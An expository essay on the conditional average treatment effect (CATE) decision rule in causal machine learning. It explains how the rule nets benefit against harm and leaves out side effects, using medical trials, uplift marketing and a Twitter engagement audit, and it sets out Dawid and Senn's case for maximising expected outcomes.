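# Maximising the conditional average treatment effect, and the harms this objective does not see

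## What the rule does and what it assumes

Causal machine learning estimates how much an action changes an outcome. An ordinary predictive model estimates a patient's risk of developing diabetes, while a causal model estimates how much an antidiabetic drug would change that risk, which is closer to what a prescribing doctor needs to know. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast for a medical readership. The same methods are also used in public programmes and marketing, for example to decide who gets job counselling or a coupon.

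People who act on such estimates commonly give each person the option with the highest expected outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. The main argument for this rule is that no other rule based on those characteristics yields a better average outcome. Critics object that the average leaves out any consequence not included in the outcome, such as the toxicity of a cancer drug when the outcome is tumour size. They also object that it hides harm to the people whom the treatment makes worse off, as long as others in their group gain more. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, describe a growing debate over how a decision rule could take harm into account.

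### Potential outcomes and the CATE

For a single treatment that a person either gets or does not get, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If higher outcomes are better, treatment helps the person when this difference is positive and hurts them when it is negative.

Nobody can compute that difference, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), by Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, points out that the individual effect stays unobservable even after the patient has recovered or died. A doctor who treats the patient learns Y(1) but can no longer learn Y(0).

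Averages are easier. Write X for the characteristics on record, such as age, sex and medical history. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, for people with characteristics x is

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the mean of the individual effects among everyone who shares those characteristics. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so the CATE is also the mean outcome with treatment minus the mean outcome without it. A trial can measure those two means on different people. If 70% of treated women over sixty survive and 60% of untreated women over sixty do, the CATE for that group is ten percentage points, although no woman in the trial revealed her own effect.

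Many papers call the CATE an "individual treatment effect". Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, objects to this and shows that the two can differ even in sign when the treatment interacts with an unrecorded variable. Suppose a drug adds a year of life for three quarters of a group and takes a year from the quarter who carry an untested gene. The CATE is a gain of half a year, although no one in the group gains half a year. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, reserve the word "personalized" for decisions that target the individual effect and call decisions based on the CATE "population-based", however finely the characteristics divide the population.

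### The CATE rule

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each person on the basis of measured characteristics. With one treatment, the CATE rule treats when the CATE is positive. With several, it picks the one with the highest expected outcome for people with the same characteristics. Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, describe treating when the estimated CATE is positive as common practice. Some users treat only when the estimated benefit exceeds a chosen threshold above zero. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) contrasts the CATE-based approach with direct policy learning, which searches for the policy with the best estimated average outcome without estimating the CATE. Direct learning also aims to maximise the average outcome, so an objection to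 that aim applies to it as well.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, spell out the view of value behind the rule. In decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good a result is for the person concerned. If a patient cares only about survival, and survival scores 1 and death 0, then utility equals the outcome Y, and the expected utility of action a is E[Y(a) | X = x], the survival rate under that action. Subtracting the survival rate without treatment, E[Y(0) | X = x], gives the action's CATE relative to no treatment. Because the same number is subtracted for every action, their order doesn't change, and the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the largest CATE.

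The rule applies the respectable principle of maximising expected utility, with the modelling choice of using the recorded outcome as the measure of utility. Some objections to the rule concern only that modelling choice, while others apply to the principle itself.

There are several ways to estimate the CATE. The simplest trains two outcome models, one on treated people and one on untreated people, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Causal forests adapt the random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Each tree divides people into groups whose treatment effects differ, and the forest also supplies confidence intervals. Doubly robust learners first fit the two outcome models and the propensity score, which is the chance that a person with given characteristics receives treatment. They then construct a stand-in for each person's unobservable effect by taking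 the predicted difference and adding a correction based on the gap between the person's actual and predicted outcomes. The correction gives more weight to people whose treatment status was unlikely given their characteristics. Finally, the learners regress the stand-ins on the characteristics. They are called doubly robust because the stand-ins average out to the CATE if either the outcome models or the propensity score is right.

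A good estimate of the CATE can still produce bad decisions. Estimators minimise their average error over everybody, including people for whom the effect is so large that no plausible error would change the decision. Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to a curved CATE. The best-fitting line crosses zero at a different point from the true curve, and everyone between the two points gets the wrong treatment. They prove that for any class of neural networks with a fixed architecture, there is some true CATE for which this happens. This problem comes from the estimation and goes away when the class of models contains the true CATE, whereas the dispute over harm would remain even with a perfect estimate.

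### What the estimate needs

Four assumptions connect the CATE to data, and Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that they apply whatever the method of estimation.

Consistency means that a treated person's recorded outcome is their Y(1), and an untreated person's is their Y(0). It fails when one label covers several treatments, or when the setting changes the response. Mueller and Pearl mention that taking part in a study creates its own fears and expectations, so a patient may respond differently in a trial than at home.

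The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is unrelated to their potential outcomes. This is hard to defend for hospital records. Doctors tend to give the more aggressive treatment to sicker patients, and if the records do not show how sick they were, the treatment looks worse than it is. Richer patients may have better access to a drug and also take it more reliably, which biases the estimate the other way. The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect, and because the rule acts on that sign, it then makes the wrong choice. The data cannot confirm the assumption, so analysts rely on medical knowledge and calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

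Overlap requires that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each option. If no doctor gives the drug to patients with kidney failure, the data contain nothing about its effect on them, and the analysis should exclude them.

Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Vaccination violates this condition, and so can promotion on an online platform, where a promoted seller may take customers from other sellers.

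A randomised trial normally secures the absence of confounding and the overlap by design. It does not by itself secure the other two.

### What the decision needs

Even if all four assumptions hold and the CATE is known exactly, acting on its sign requires further assumptions about what matters to the person. No trial, however large, can guarantee that these hold.

The rule needs one number that captures everything of importance. Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, give the example of heart-failure studies, where death, stroke and hospitalisation are all of primary interest. Using a single CATE requires either dropping two of the three or deciding how many hospital stays equal one stroke. Cardiology trials can instead use the Win Ratio, which pairs treated with untreated patients and compares them on death first, then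 on stroke if both survived, and on hospitalisation only if neither had a stroke. This respects the order of severity without assigning a weight to each event, but the result is no longer a difference of two means, so the CATE does not cover it. Expected utility can handle several outcomes if the utility function weighs them, so the problem comes from using one recorded outcome in place of utility.

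The rule also assumes that only the mean outcome within a group matters. Parnas and colleagues imagine an intervention that costs many low-paid people a little each month and brings a handful of high-paid people a lot. If ninety people lose 20 dollars each and ten gain 1,000 each, the average gain is 82 dollars, so the CATE rule recommends the intervention although nine in ten people lose by it. The example fails if earlier salary is among the recorded characteristics, because the low-paid then form their own group with a negative CATE, and the rule does not recommend treating them. A defender could add that a dollar means more to the poor than to the rich, and that scaling the outcome to reflect this might make the average negative. The problem remains when the recorded characteristics don't predict who will lose and the scale of the outcome is not in dispute.

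The rule also assumes that treatment has no drawbacks beyond those measured in the outcome, such as expense or side effects. Scauda and colleagues give the standard result for a limited budget, which is to rank groups by their CATE divided by the cost of treating them and treat them in that order until the money runs out. A group that gains ten points at a cost of one unit then comes before a group that gains fifteen points at a cost of three, whereas the CATE alone would put the second group first. Side effects are harder to account for than money because spending is already recorded. Frauen and colleagues count it as an advantage of the CATE that practitioners can weigh the estimated benefit against side effects before they decide. A doctor who reads the estimate can do this, but an automated system that treats whenever the estimate is positive ignores side effects unless someone has built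 them into it. Setting the threshold above zero is a rough fix, because it makes the same allowance for every patient when side effects may affect only a few.

The last assumption is that outcomes are measured over a long enough period to capture the effects that matter. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives two typical outcomes: whether a user of an online platform stays through the next quarter, and whether an unemployed person finds work within the following year. By these measures, a user who stays for the quarter but quits in disgust a month later counts as a success, while a training course that leads to a better job after fourteen months counts as a failure. Whoever runs the experiment usually has practical reasons to choose a short period.

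### Benefit minus harm

When the outcome has only two values, simple algebra shows what the CATE contains. Let 1 stand for survival and 0 for death. Every patient in a group belongs to one of four types: those who survive with or without treatment, those who die with or without it, those whom treatment saves (Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0), and those whom treatment kills (Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1). The survivors under treatment are the patients who survive either way plus those whom treatment saves. The survivors without treatment are the patients who survive either way plus those whom treatment would have killed:

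P(Y(1) = 1) = P(survives either way) + P(benefit)

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(survives either way) + P(harm)

Subtract the second line from the first, and the patients who survive either way cancel:

CATE = P(benefit) − P(harm).

Mueller and Pearl give this proof in a footnote. Kallus uses the same accounting. He scores each person +1 if the change helps them, 0 if it doesn't affect them and −1 if it harms them, so the mean score is the share helped minus the share harmed. He calls the share harmed the "fraction negatively affected"; a shorter name is the harm rate.

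The derivation holds even if a patient's response to the same dose varies by chance, because it needs only a probability for each of the four combinations of potential outcomes. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study causal models in which such chance is irreducible. They prove that, without extra restrictions, these models allow exactly the same combinations of potential outcomes as deterministic ones.

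The rule uses only the net effect, which can be the same in very different situations. Mueller and Pearl describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect no one, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Kallus gives a commercial example, an A/B test (an experiment that shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users) in which half the users shown each version click. The change may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have won over half the users and driven away the other half. He concludes, correctly, that a change with zero average effect should not be called harmless on that basis. Except in degenerate cases, the experiment alone gives at best a range for the harm rate.

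The example from Richens and colleagues has become a reference point because both treatments in it clearly work. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under treatment 1, half of the uncured 40% survive anyway, so total survival is 60 + 20 = 80%. Survival under treatment 2 is also 80%. Survival without treatment is 50%, so both treatments have a CATE of 30 percentage points, and the CATE rule ranks them equally.

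The types behind the two figures differ. Out of 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Total who survive if treated | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because at worst the disease continues as if untreated. Treatment 2 kills twenty people, ten of whom would have lived without treatment. But it also saves ten more people than treatment 1, so both treatments save a net 30 lives (30 − 0 and 40 − 10).

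In an appendix, Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of a patient's natural robustness to the disease, so half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. The figure of ten deaths depends on this assumption, which can't be checked from survival rates alone. If the allergy affected only patients whom the disease would have killed, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it affected only robust patients, the treatment would harm twenty in a hundred. Survival would be 80% in all three cases. The conclusion that treatment 1 harms nobody also depends on something the survival rates don't show, that the drug either cures or does nothing. The example proves that treatments with equal CATEs can cause unequal harm, but how often this happens with real drugs is an empirical question it doesn't address.

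### Omitted outcomes and individual harm

An omitted outcome is an effect of treatment that is not part of the outcome being maximised. For example, a chemotherapy may shrink the tumour and damage the heart, while the objective includes only the effect on the tumour. Individual harm occurs when a person ends up worse off under the chosen action than they would have been under the default action, such as no treatment or the current standard of care. An example is a patient who dies of treatment 2 but would have recovered without it.

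Critics of the rule often raise omitted outcomes and individual harm together, but the remedies differ. An omitted outcome, such as heart damage, can be measured and added to the objective, although people may still disagree about how to weight it. Identifying individual harm requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient under the alternative treatment, which no extra measurement on that patient can reveal.

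A more complete objective does not make individual harm count either. Richens and colleagues generalise the subtraction above by proving that, for any utility function, the expected utility of an action minus that of the default action equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Even if the utility includes heart damage, pain and regret, the gains of some patients will still cancel the losses of others. They therefore propose a harm-penalised utility, which subtracts an extra amount for harm.

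Mueller and Pearl show how different the two problems are by adding temporary pain relief to their example of a drug with zero average effect. If the drug has no effect on anyone's survival, every patient should want it. If it saves a tenth of patients and kills a tenth, a patient in mild pain has good reason to refuse it, while one in unbearable pain might accept the risk. An analyst who adds the missing pain relief to the objective corrects a real omission. But the CATE then rises from zero by the same amount for both versions of the drug, so the rule recommends either version to everybody, including the one that kills one patient in ten.

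## Why harm drops out in medicine and recommendation

The drugs in these examples are hypothetical. To see whether real systems share the problem, it helps to check which outcome the developers chose, what rule turns the estimate into a recommendation, and where, if anywhere, the system accounts for side effects.

### Two medical models

IgA nephropathy is an inflammation of the kidney's filters and a leading cause of kidney failure. Corticosteroids may slow the disease, but trial results conflict, and the side effects can be life-threatening. In *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for the patients for whom the drugs work. They used the records of 1,022 patients from Europe, Asia and North America, building their model on 464 and testing it on the other 558. For each patient they had clinical data such as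 blood pressure and protein in the urine, pathologists' scores of the kidney biopsy, and software measurements of the biopsy images.

The outcome was the time, within five years of the biopsy, before a patient's kidney function fell by at least half or the kidneys failed. The researchers estimated the effect of steroids on that time with the X-learner, which first fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients. For each treated patient, it subtracts the predicted outcome without treatment from the actual outcome, and for each untreated patient, it subtracts the actual outcome from the predicted outcome with treatment. It then fits two more models to predict these differences from the patients' characteristics, and estimates the CATE as a weighted average of their predictions. The weights come from the propensity score, which helps when far more patients were untreated than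 treated.

Hölscher and colleagues recommended steroids for the third of patients with the largest estimated effect and no steroids for the rest. In the top third of the test group, steroids were associated with about five more months free of progression (0.43 years, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73). In the other two thirds, the difference was close to zero. Steroids had shown no significant benefit across all patients, so the model seems to have found a group whose benefit the average concealed. The evidence is modest because only 49 of the 558 test patients reached the kidney endpoint, and doctors chose who got steroids rather than assigning them at random. The researchers want randomised trials to confirm the result.

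Side effects come up twice in the study. The introduction gives them as a reason for wanting better predictions, and the researchers excluded patients with very poor kidney function because earlier studies had found many more serious adverse events among them. For everyone else, the recommendation depends only on the estimated effect on the kidneys. Even a fatal side effect would not count as a bad outcome, because death is not part of the endpoint.

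The omission matters more because lower kidney function was one of the two strongest predictors of benefit, so patients with lower kidney function are more likely to be in the top third. If the risk of serious adverse events also rises as kidney function falls among the patients who stayed in the study, the model directs steroids towards the people they are most likely to injure. The study did not test whether the risk rises in this way.

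Hölscher and colleagues estimate that their recommendations would cut steroid use by 60.7%, which suggests fewer side effects. But the figure seems to count only the patients who would stop, since it matches the 68 of 112 steroid-treated test patients who fell outside the top third. It leaves out the patients in the top third who had not received steroids and would start. Following the recommendation in full would raise the number on steroids from 112 to 186, the size of the top third. That may well be right for their kidneys, but it would expose two thirds more patients to the side effects.

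The "high-benefit approach" is an even plainer case of the CATE rule. Doctors usually offer preventive treatment to people at high risk of disease, although treatment does not always help those people most. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews studies that select patients by estimated benefit instead. Its main example is *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023), which uses data from SPRINT, a large randomised trial that compared a systolic blood-pressure target below 120 with one below 140. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa trained a causal forest on the trial data and compared two policies. One gave intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130, and the other to everyone whose estimated reduction in cardiovascular risk was above zero. The average reduction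 among the people selected was 1.65 percentage points under the first policy and 9.36 under the second. Some of that gap follows from the design, since people chosen for large estimated effects will tend to have a large average estimated effect. They conclude that the approach still needs validation.

Inoue mentions side effects once, as a drawback of treating high-risk patients who do not respond. The high-benefit rule does not account for them, although SPRINT documented several. *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management* reports that intensive treatment led to more acute kidney injury. Physician's Weekly, in *Intensive BP Lowering Cuts Major Adverse CV Events, Mortality*, also reports low blood pressure, electrolyte abnormalities and fainting.

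In a *Lancet* study by Guo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, intensive control lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by 1.73 percentage points and raised the rate of adverse events by 1.82. After weighting the events, the researchers still found a net benefit on average, so counting side effects need not change the advice for a typical patient. It could change the advice for a patient whose expected cardiovascular gain is barely above zero, because under the high-benefit rule that patient is treated whatever the chance of kidney injury. Pal, in a news report on another analysis of SPRINT, writes that the participants with high predicted benefit were also the most likely to have treatment-related adverse events, though these were generally mild and passed quickly.

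Inoue's other examples include two studies that used the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which measured the effects of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Coverage improved blood pressure in a group of people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. It reduced the risk of depression most among older people with extensive physical or mental illness. A programme with limited places would therefore enrol different people depending on which outcome its planners chose to improve.

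When Inoue writes that treatment may harm some groups of people, "harm" means a negative estimated effect on the chosen outcome. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*. They tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. Their "harm group" consists of patients whose estimated effect on the trial's outcome, such as death or dependency, is zero or worse. Aspirin can cause bleeding, and this outcome includes bleeds that kill or disable the patient but not milder ones. It therefore leaves out less than the narrower kidney endpoint does. None of the 17 methods was consistently reliable, and effects estimated on one part of the data did not hold in the rest, so a doctor could not have relied on them to identify even the patients for whom aspirin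 worsens the main outcome.

### Uplift modelling and sleeping dogs

Companies call the CATE "uplift" when the treatment is an advertisement, a discount or a message and the outcome is a click, a purchase or a renewed subscription. An ordinary marketing model finds the customers most likely to buy. Many would buy anyway, so giving them a discount costs money without changing whether they buy. An uplift model instead ranks customers by the estimated change in their chance of buying, and the company spends its budget from the top of the list down.

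Marketers have their own names for the four types of people in the survival example. "Persuadables" buy only if the company contacts them, "sure things" buy either way, and "lost causes" never buy. "Sleeping dogs" would have bought or stayed if left alone, but contact drives them away. For instance, a renewal reminder may prompt a customer to cancel their subscription.

Sleeping dogs, the customers who cancel because they were sent a reminder, cost the company money, so it has a reason to look for them. An uplift model can help the company avoid them only if their recorded characteristics distinguish them from other customers. If eight in 100 similar customers renew because of the reminder and three cancel because of it, a company following the rule sends it to all 100, because the net effect is five more renewals.

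Negative uplift measures the company's loss, so it is a poor guide to whether a customer is worse off. Someone prompted by a campaign to cancel a forgotten subscription is a sleeping dog to the seller, but has probably made a sensible decision. If the campaign persuades someone to buy a discounted gadget, that customer is a persuadable, and the seller counts the sale as a success even if the customer regrets it a week later.

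### From uplift to recommendations

A conventional recommender gets credit whenever a user buys an item it recommended, even if the user would have found the item unaided. Sato and colleagues instead targeted the purchases that a recommendation causes, in *Uplift-Based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders* (2019). Schnabel and colleagues had already applied the idea of a treatment to recommendations in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), but their aim was to deal with bias in the data that developers use to train and test recommenders.

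Sato and colleagues had to construct training labels because nobody can observe what a user would have bought without the recommendation. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes how they sorted user-item pairs into four classes, according to whether the system had recommended the item and whether the user had bought it. They then drew positive and negative examples from these classes and trained the model as if the examples were true labels. These labels are only a rough substitute, because a user who bought a recommended item might have bought it anyway. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that in later work they weighted the logged data by the inverse of the propensity score to remove bias.

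All this improves the causal estimate without changing what is estimated. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) defines uplift as the increase in user interactions that recommendations cause, and attributes the industry's interest in it to the hope of higher rewards. *Treatment Effect Estimation for User Interest Exploration on Recommender Systems* (2024) presents a recommender whose treatment is the share of recommendations from each category of items. It measures interest by click-through rate. The model estimates how the rate in a category would respond to a larger or smaller share, then picks the best mix for each user.

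Companies that have put uplift models into production report commercial outcomes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested a new coupon model on 10% of its traffic. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) reports 18.14% more coupon revenue than under the previous model, a better return on investment and better-calibrated predictions. Kuaishou then fully deployed the new model in its live-stream advertising slots.

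*LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a month-long test at the delivery company iFood, on customers in Brazil who had stopped ordering. The existing system forecast how many orders each promotion would bring from each of about 50 customer segments. The new one allowed more than 1,000 groups under the same budget. Finer groups help a company avoid wasting discounts. But an order from a customer who drifted away counts the same as one from a customer who gave up takeaway food to save money, and finer groups do not help the company tell the two apart unless its records show the difference.

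Side effects can enter these models when they cost the company money. A promotion may cannibalise sales by taking them from other sellers or other offers on the same platform. *CanniUplift* (2026) corrects the estimated effect for this. In a week-long test in October 2025, the correction lowered marketing costs by 2.45% and raised the additional value of goods sold across the platform by 4.08%. Even a gain on one commercial measure can hide a loss on another. *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) reports a 14-day test on 300,000 items in which the number of orders rose by 3.5% while the total value of goods sold fell by 2.6%.

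These papers report gains in revenue and sales, which do not show whether customers were glad of what they bought. A platform may also track complaints or cancellations without publishing them.

### What engagement ranking did on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. At the time, the algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it, linger on it or engage with it in other ways, and ranked tweets by those predictions. An uplift model, which ranks by CATE, would instead estimate how much showing a tweet changes engagement. The audit therefore tests what happens when a platform optimises engagement, and it is relevant to uplift models only insofar as they also target engagement.

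In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which Twitter's chronological timeline would have shown. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order, judging the emotions in each tweet, reporting how it made them feel, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person rated tweets from both timelines, differences between people could not explain the results.

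Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). The political tweets it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave qualitatively similar results for the content of the tweets, so the pattern doesn't depend on how participants read them.

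Anger is not always a harm, since a user may want to read angry tweets about an injustice. The question about what people wanted to see is therefore more relevant to harm. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, but this doesn't mean they disliked them, and the result covers only political tweets. The study measured reactions to about twenty tweets in a survey, so it can't show whether people who use the algorithmic timeline for years come to regret it.

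Milli and colleagues cite earlier randomised experiments at Twitter, which found that the algorithmic timeline increased the time users spent on the platform. A company that compares two timelines in a randomised experiment and keeps the one with more average time spent is applying the CATE rule to its users as a single group. The algorithmic timeline comes out ahead on time spent, but this comparison does not count the hostility or the unwanted political tweets.

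### Where the omission comes from

Harm drops out partly because of how researchers compare methods. Curth, Svensson and colleagues, in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), examined the benchmarks for CATE estimators in machine learning and found that most papers report only one score, the square root of the average squared gap between the estimated and the true CATE. Researchers can't observe the true CATE in real data, so they simulate the outcomes. The most popular benchmark uses the characteristics of 747 infants from a trial of specialist child care for premature babies to generate artificial outcomes with and without the care. In some of its simulated versions, the care does enormous damage to some infants. Curth and colleagues point out that this does not fit the results of the real trial. The damage is an unintended result of the formula that generates the outcomes.

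They recommend that benchmarks also score the treatment decisions that follow from the estimates, and that designers vary how much a treatment helps or harms. This would expose a method that treats groups it should leave alone. The scores they suggest still concern a single outcome. A simulated benchmark could also count individual harm because it contains both potential outcomes for every infant, but the count would depend on how the designer had linked the two.

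Tests on real data have the same focus. Marketing researchers often use a randomised trial of emails to 64,000 customers, one of several public datasets that *FunnelCausalNet* (2026) lists. Hölscher's and Chen's teams both report the "c-for-benefit", which measures how well a model separates patients who gain more from those who gain less. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the analyst pairs a treated patient with an untreated one for whom the model predicts the same effect. If the treated patient dies and the untreated one survives, the pair counts as "treatment harm". But the treated patient might also have died without treatment, so the label does not identify individual harm.

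Benchmarks may explain why new methods rarely come with a test on side effects, but they can't explain why a medical team applying those methods would leave side effects out. The team can run the same estimator once for the main outcome and once for adverse events, much as the Oregon studies estimated effects on both blood pressure and depression. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe a standard set-up with one outcome, such as tumour size, but they also suggest using causal machine learning to find patients in whom a drug's metabolism leads to serious side effects.

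In some cases, the rarity of a harm is a better excuse for leaving it out. Trial designers usually recruit enough patients to detect an average effect on the primary endpoint, and it takes many more to learn how an effect varies between patients. This fits the two aspirin trials well. Even with some 40,000 patients, they found only a small and statistically non-significant excess of bleeding, so there was little hope of predicting which patients aspirin would cause to bleed. Rarity does not explain the omission in the blood-pressure trials, where adverse events rose by about as much as cardiovascular events fell. In the kidney study, the main outcome was itself uncommon, with only 89 of the 1,022 patients reaching it, but the researchers still modelled its variation.

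Recommender systems have plenty of data, but their logs record what people do, so they don't show regret unless the user later acts on it, for example by returning the item or closing the account. Milli and colleagues had to build a browser extension and run a survey to find out what users wanted to see. They did this with 806 participants, which shows that a platform could collect such answers too, at least from a sample of its users. Several research groups have proposed recommenders that use stated preferences or whether users come back.

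Whether a platform estimates a harm that its log doesn't record depends on the platform's interests. Cannibalised sales aren't identifiable in the log, because nobody can see what a customer would have bought from another seller. *CanniUplift* estimates them anyway, because ignoring them wasted the platform's money. A customer's regret, by contrast, may cost the platform nothing during the weeks that a test lasts. Measuring retention may not protect users, even if unhappy users tend to leave. Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for their ability to bring users back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Conflicting interests explain little in the medical cases, where doctor and patient both want to avoid kidney injury.

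Under decision theory, a rule can justifiably ignore individual harm, because maximising expected utility lets gains and losses cancel, as Richens and colleagues showed. But the rule should still count every outcome the patient cares about, since utility is supposed to include them all. Health economists come closer to this ideal. In *Machine Learning Methods to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects*, Zhang, Kreif and colleagues (2024) describe models that inform decisions about funding a treatment and can draw on survival, quality of life, adverse events and costs. However, they classify machine-learning methods for this purpose by how well the methods handle confounding, survival times and uncertainty, which all concern how to estimate an effect properly once someone has chosen the outcome.

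A rule built on measured averages leaves out individual harm because nobody can observe it. That reason doesn't apply to side effects, whose average rates can be measured. SPRINT's investigators counted kidney injuries under both blood-pressure targets, so an analyst can estimate how much intensive treatment raises the risk of these injuries for patients of a given age and kidney function.

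## The case for maximising the expected outcome

Defenders of the CATE rule agree that it takes no account of individual harm, and think it should not. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment on what would have happened to a patient under the option not chosen. Their main argument is a short proof about numbers of recoveries, which doesn't depend on their philosophical objection to potential outcomes.

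### Why no other rule yields more recoveries

Suppose a doctor knows from data on similar patients that people with characteristics x recover with probability p(x) if treated and q(x) if not. The CATE is p(x) − q(x). In Dawid and Senn's example, 49% recover with treatment and 21% without, so the CATE is 28 percentage points.

A policy may treat everyone in this group, no one, or a fraction d(x) chosen by lot. The share who recover is

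d(x) p(x) + (1 − d(x)) q(x) = q(x) + d(x) CATE(x).

No policy can change q(x). The other term is largest when d(x) is 1 where the CATE is positive and 0 where it is negative, so making that choice in every group gives the most expected recoveries overall. In the example, treating everyone yields 49 recoveries per hundred patients, while treating three quarters of them yields 42. Another rule based on the same characteristics can do as well as the CATE rule only if the two differ solely where the CATE is zero.

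The same reasoning applies when doses are scarce. Each dose raises the expected number of recoveries by the CATE of the patient who receives it, so doctors should start with the largest CATE and work down until the doses run out or the CATE turns negative. The patient with the best prospects under treatment doesn't always come first. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of recovery with the drug and 80% without, and another has 40% with it and 10% without. Giving the only dose to the first yields 1.0 expected recoveries between them (0.9 + 0.1), and giving it to the second yields 1.2 (0.8 + 0.4). For outcomes such as survival time, Dawid and Senn replace the chance of recovery with expected utility, and the reasoning is the same.

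This proof does not use the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Treating everyone produces 49 recoveries per hundred people whether treatment saves 28% and harms nobody or saves 49% and harms 21%.

A doctor can't do better by guessing a patient's type. Dawid and Senn compare this to guessing a missing test result. The doctor could work out the chance of recovery given each possible result, then average these chances according to how common the results are. This average is the chance of recovery for patients whose result is unknown, which the doctor already had. Averaging over the four types of patient likewise gives back p and q. Running the test can help, because the result places the patient in a smaller group with its own CATE.

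### What departing from the rule costs

Dawid and Senn argue that fewer patients recover whenever a rule that weighs individual harm disagrees with the CATE rule. They illustrate this with the group in which treatment saves 49% and harms 21%. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously might treat only if benefit is more than three times as common as harm. Because 49% is less than three times 21%, this doctor would not treat these patients, and 21 in a hundred would recover instead of 49. They find it hard to see how anyone could call that ethical.

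They chose the factor of three themselves, and they note that Mueller and Pearl used a factor of two in a parallel example with different numbers. With a factor of two, this group would get the treatment. A mild penalty on harm loses recoveries only in groups where benefit barely exceeds harm. If two options tie, as the two treatments with 80% survival do in the example from Richens and colleagues, the proof doesn't determine which to prefer, and choosing the one with less individual harm loses no recoveries.

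Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point about deaths. They discuss a proposal by Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang to count killing a patient by treatment as worse than letting one die by withholding it. Optimising a utility with this weighting amounts to minimising total deaths subject to limits on the number of deaths of each kind. The ordinary rule minimises deaths without these limits. Adding a constraint can never lower a minimum and usually raises it, so in general "more people will die" under the proposal.

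Sarvet and Stensrud, who say that they promote neither approach, acknowledge that supporters of the proposal may not regard all deaths as equal and may therefore think the extra deaths are justified. They answer that nobody can check what was gained in return. Because a patient's type always stays hidden, nobody can observe how much utility the patient ended up with or compare two policies by counting results. Patients may accept this for themselves, but a government that writes it into policy imposes an untestable belief on everyone. A policy that counts only deaths also imposes a view, that their cause is irrelevant, but its results can be counted.

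The CATE rule is also simpler to apply because it doesn't use the harm rate, for which trials generally give only a range. Anyone who penalises harm needs a further principle for deciding within that range, such as guarding against the worst case or averaging over the possibilities, and these principles can recommend different treatments even with unlimited data.

### Dawid's objection to potential outcomes

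In the early 1970s, Dawid heard the statistician Donald Rubin present potential outcomes at a seminar. He recalls in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interview by Vovk and Shafer, that he thought the approach was "absolutely the wrong way to go about things". The two have disagreed about it for about fifty years. Dawid holds that statisticians should make claims about things people can observe, so that the claims can turn out to be wrong.

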